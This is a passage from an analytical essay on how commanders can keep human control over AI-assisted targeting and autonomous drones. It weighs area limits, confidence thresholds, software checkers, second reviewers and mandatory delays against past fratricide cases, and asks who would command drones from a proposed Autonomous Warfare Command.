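Commanders can also decide beforehand. A commander might let drones attack rocket launchers in one ten-kilometre square between midnight and 4 a.m., but nothing within 500 metres of a village. The U.S. Department of Defense already requires autonomous weapons to stay within the commander's intended time and area. Major Brady's proposal to give aircrew more freedom far from friendly troops follows similar reasoning.

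This design keeps working when the enemy jams the radio. It also lets the commander think about villages and friendly patrols well before the strike instead of in the last ninety seconds. Software can follow a line on a map more reliably than a tired pilot can.

But it follows the line just as reliably when the line is wrong. The controller at Nasiriyah set this kind of limit when he cleared the A-10s to attack anything north of the canal. Drones obeying him would also have attacked Charlie Company, perhaps faster. Limits that expire unless someone renews them would reduce the danger from old information, but he would probably have renewed his, since he was sure no Marines were there.

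Limits on the type of target would have been more useful in the Tornado case. Under the narrower criteria that the British inquiry called for, the software might never have presented the aircraft to the Patriot crew as a missile.

### Authority that shifts with the system's confidence

*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, an article in The Strategist about the Australian forces, proposes building thresholds into decision-support software at which the system would send a recommendation to a person for review before anyone acted on it. Designers could base these thresholds on the system's confidence. For example, recommendations above 0.95 might go straight to a weapons crew, those between 0.7 and 0.95 might go to a targeting officer for review, and the software might drop the rest.

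The advantage would be that people could spend their time on the doubtful cases. But even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that targets with a score of 0.95 are correct 95 per cent of the time, 50 out of every 1,000 such targets would be wrong, and no targeting officer would review them. If the scores are too high, more than 50 would be wrong.

A high score can also mean only that a building closely matches the software's records, which may be ten years out of date. In a case like Minab, a confidence threshold might have exempted the school from review.

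Workload is another difficulty. Smoke, bad weather or jamming could push hundreds of targets below the threshold in the same few minutes, so the reviewers would get most of their work when the information was worst.

The idea is more promising if the trigger is a known fault or a contradiction, neither of which requires a confidence score. The Black Hawks gave the F-15s a one-second friendly reply, and a rule that sent the decision to someone more senior after any friendly reply, however brief, might have saved them. The *Gettysburg*'s system could have required a second officer's agreement whenever its identification equipment was down, which would also have alerted the people on watch to the outage.

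### AI as a checker of human choices

Software can also look for mistakes in targets that people have already chosen. Several targeting experts have hoped for software that automatically compares military target files with public sites such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. If a map showed a school where the file showed a barracks, a person would check the target again. The April doctrine also suggests using AI to check whether data from several sources agree.

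After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for errors and for facts that would rule out a target. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, which cites Bloomberg, also reports that officials thought some staff at U.S. Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI. Those staff might now check less carefully themselves, assuming the new functions will catch whatever they miss.

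At Gaora Tui, a simple checker could have flagged at once that the reported friendly position had jumped from one side of the target to the other. At Baghuz, it could have alerted the strike cell to another drone overhead, if it had been allowed access to information about that drone. At Nasiriyah, it would have been much less useful unless Charlie Company's position had been in the system.

Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning. Off Le Havre, the wing commander correctly told his superiors that the ships looked British, but they ordered him to attack. If staff can dismiss a checker's warning with one click, they may get used to doing so, particularly if most warnings are false. But if every warning blocks a strike, a false one could leave troops under fire without help. A reasonable middle course would be to block planned strikes until a named person has answered the warning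 in writing, but let commanders override the warning when troops are in immediate danger.

### Two reviewers and one old record

The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, which requires a second person to agree to riskier AI-recommended strikes, such as those likely to harm civilians or based on an ally's software. The rule helps less if both people can make the same mistake.

Suppose a list contains 100 wrong targets, and each reviewer misses 20 per cent of them. The first reviewer lets 20 through. If the second checks independently, he or she misses 20 per cent of those 20, which leaves four. Together they miss 4 per cent:

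0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Now suppose that every target they miss is wrong because of the same outdated record. The second reviewer reads that record, finds that everything matches and misses the same 20, so the pair still miss 20 per cent.

Most real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose both reviewers miss 10 of the 100 wrong targets because they rely on the outdated record, and each misses another 10 of the remaining 90 through ordinary slips. If the slips are independent, both reviewers will miss only about one of the 90, so about 11 wrong targets get through.

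| | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 20 missed | 4 missed | About 1 missed |
| Old record hides 10 targets | 20 missed | About 11 missed | About 10 missed |
| Old record explains every miss | 20 missed | 20 missed | 20 missed |

In the middle row, a third reviewer catches about one more wrong target. Replacing the old record would let reviewers catch most of the other ten. A headquarters that can afford either another officer or newer satellite images should therefore first find out why its reviewers miss wrong targets.

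The same arithmetic applies when one reviewer is a machine. A checker adds little if it reads the same target file as the officer, but could add a lot if it looks at this week's images. Two people can also lose their independence by talking to each other, as the F-15 pilots did. Ideally, a second reviewer should reach an answer before hearing the first reviewer's or the software's.

Adding reviewers also increases the number of correct targets that are wrongly rejected. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct targets, independently of each other, and either can stop a strike, together they will reject nearly 10 per cent. A wrong rejection usually delays a planned attack while someone checks again, but it could leave troops who call for help without air support.

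### A minimum decision time

A commander could forbid anyone to approve a target until a set time has passed, say five minutes. This is the least developed of the six designs. The Strategist comes close, since its thresholds are meant to slow decisions that could escalate a conflict, but they only require someone to review a recommendation and don't set how long the review must take. Holbrook and colleagues suggested a similar idea, a pause before AI advice.

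The loss of the Tornado is the best evidence for a compulsory delay, since the software would probably soon have corrected its mistake. A delay could also have given the F-15 pilots and the controllers time to compare what they knew about the Black Hawks.

Air defence is also where delay is most dangerous. Any sensible rule would make an exception for self-defence, and such exceptions can widen, as they did for the American task force in Syria.

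Extra time is also useless if people spend it looking at the same evidence, as the controller and bomber crew did at Gaora Tui. A better rule would require a specific check during the wait, such as getting a new image or calling a unit that can see the target. The Cove's article suggests that legal advisers ask themselves what they would want to know if they had ten more seconds. Commanders could use the answers to decide which checks are worth the delay.

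### Drones from the Autonomous Warfare Command

All six designs assume that everyone knows which commander is in charge of the system. A planned American headquarters could make that less clear. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

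The memo describes the command's approved mission as working with the forces and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems in large numbers, and to "deliver persistent combat power". The first part sounds like a supplier's work, but the quoted phrase could mean that the command will also fight.

Its legal position is also unsettled. The president can create a combatant command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's defense bill would set up a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers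 he already has.

Suppose the command sends 50 armed drones to the Pacific, and they search a valley where an army brigade is fighting. A patrol from the brigade changes its route. Who can order the drones away from the patrol?

The clearest public guidance is a letter of 19 October from the project's two leaders. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that regional commanders must be able to "wield" the new systems in combat and that each region should choose its own mix. This suggests that the Pacific commander would direct the drones. But the published plans do not specify whether that commander would have operational control, narrower tactical control or only a promise of support, or who would be the target engagement authority.

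The safest arrangement for the patrol would give the Pacific commander operational control of the drones while they are in the region, and let that commander pass tactical control to the brigade. The brigade could then call the drones off without asking another headquarters. The airmen's old objection to dividing aircraft among ground commanders is weaker for cheap drones than for bombers, since the Pentagon hopes to have the drones in large numbers.

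If the new command kept control of the drones and only supported the brigade, the two would need an agreed way to stop an attack within seconds. If it ran its own missions in the valley, the brigade might not know the drones were there, much as the air operations centre did not know about the strike at Baghuz. The Army is also setting up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, so the brigade could have drones overhead from more than one organisation.

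Control of the software may matter as much as control of the flights. Suppose the new command updates the drones overnight to recognise a type of enemy truck, and the brigade's local allies drive the same truck. The brigade's drones would now behave differently even though its orders had not changed. The Black Hawk crews had a similar problem when the air component introduced a new identification code that never reached them.

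Directive 3000.09 makes combatant commanders responsible for using autonomous weapons in line with their testing and approval. If the Autonomous Warfare Command becomes a combatant command, both it and Pacific Command could have that duty for the same drones. The Pentagon could avoid this overlap by giving the regional commander the right to refuse an update until local staff have checked it against the forces, allies and civilians in the area.
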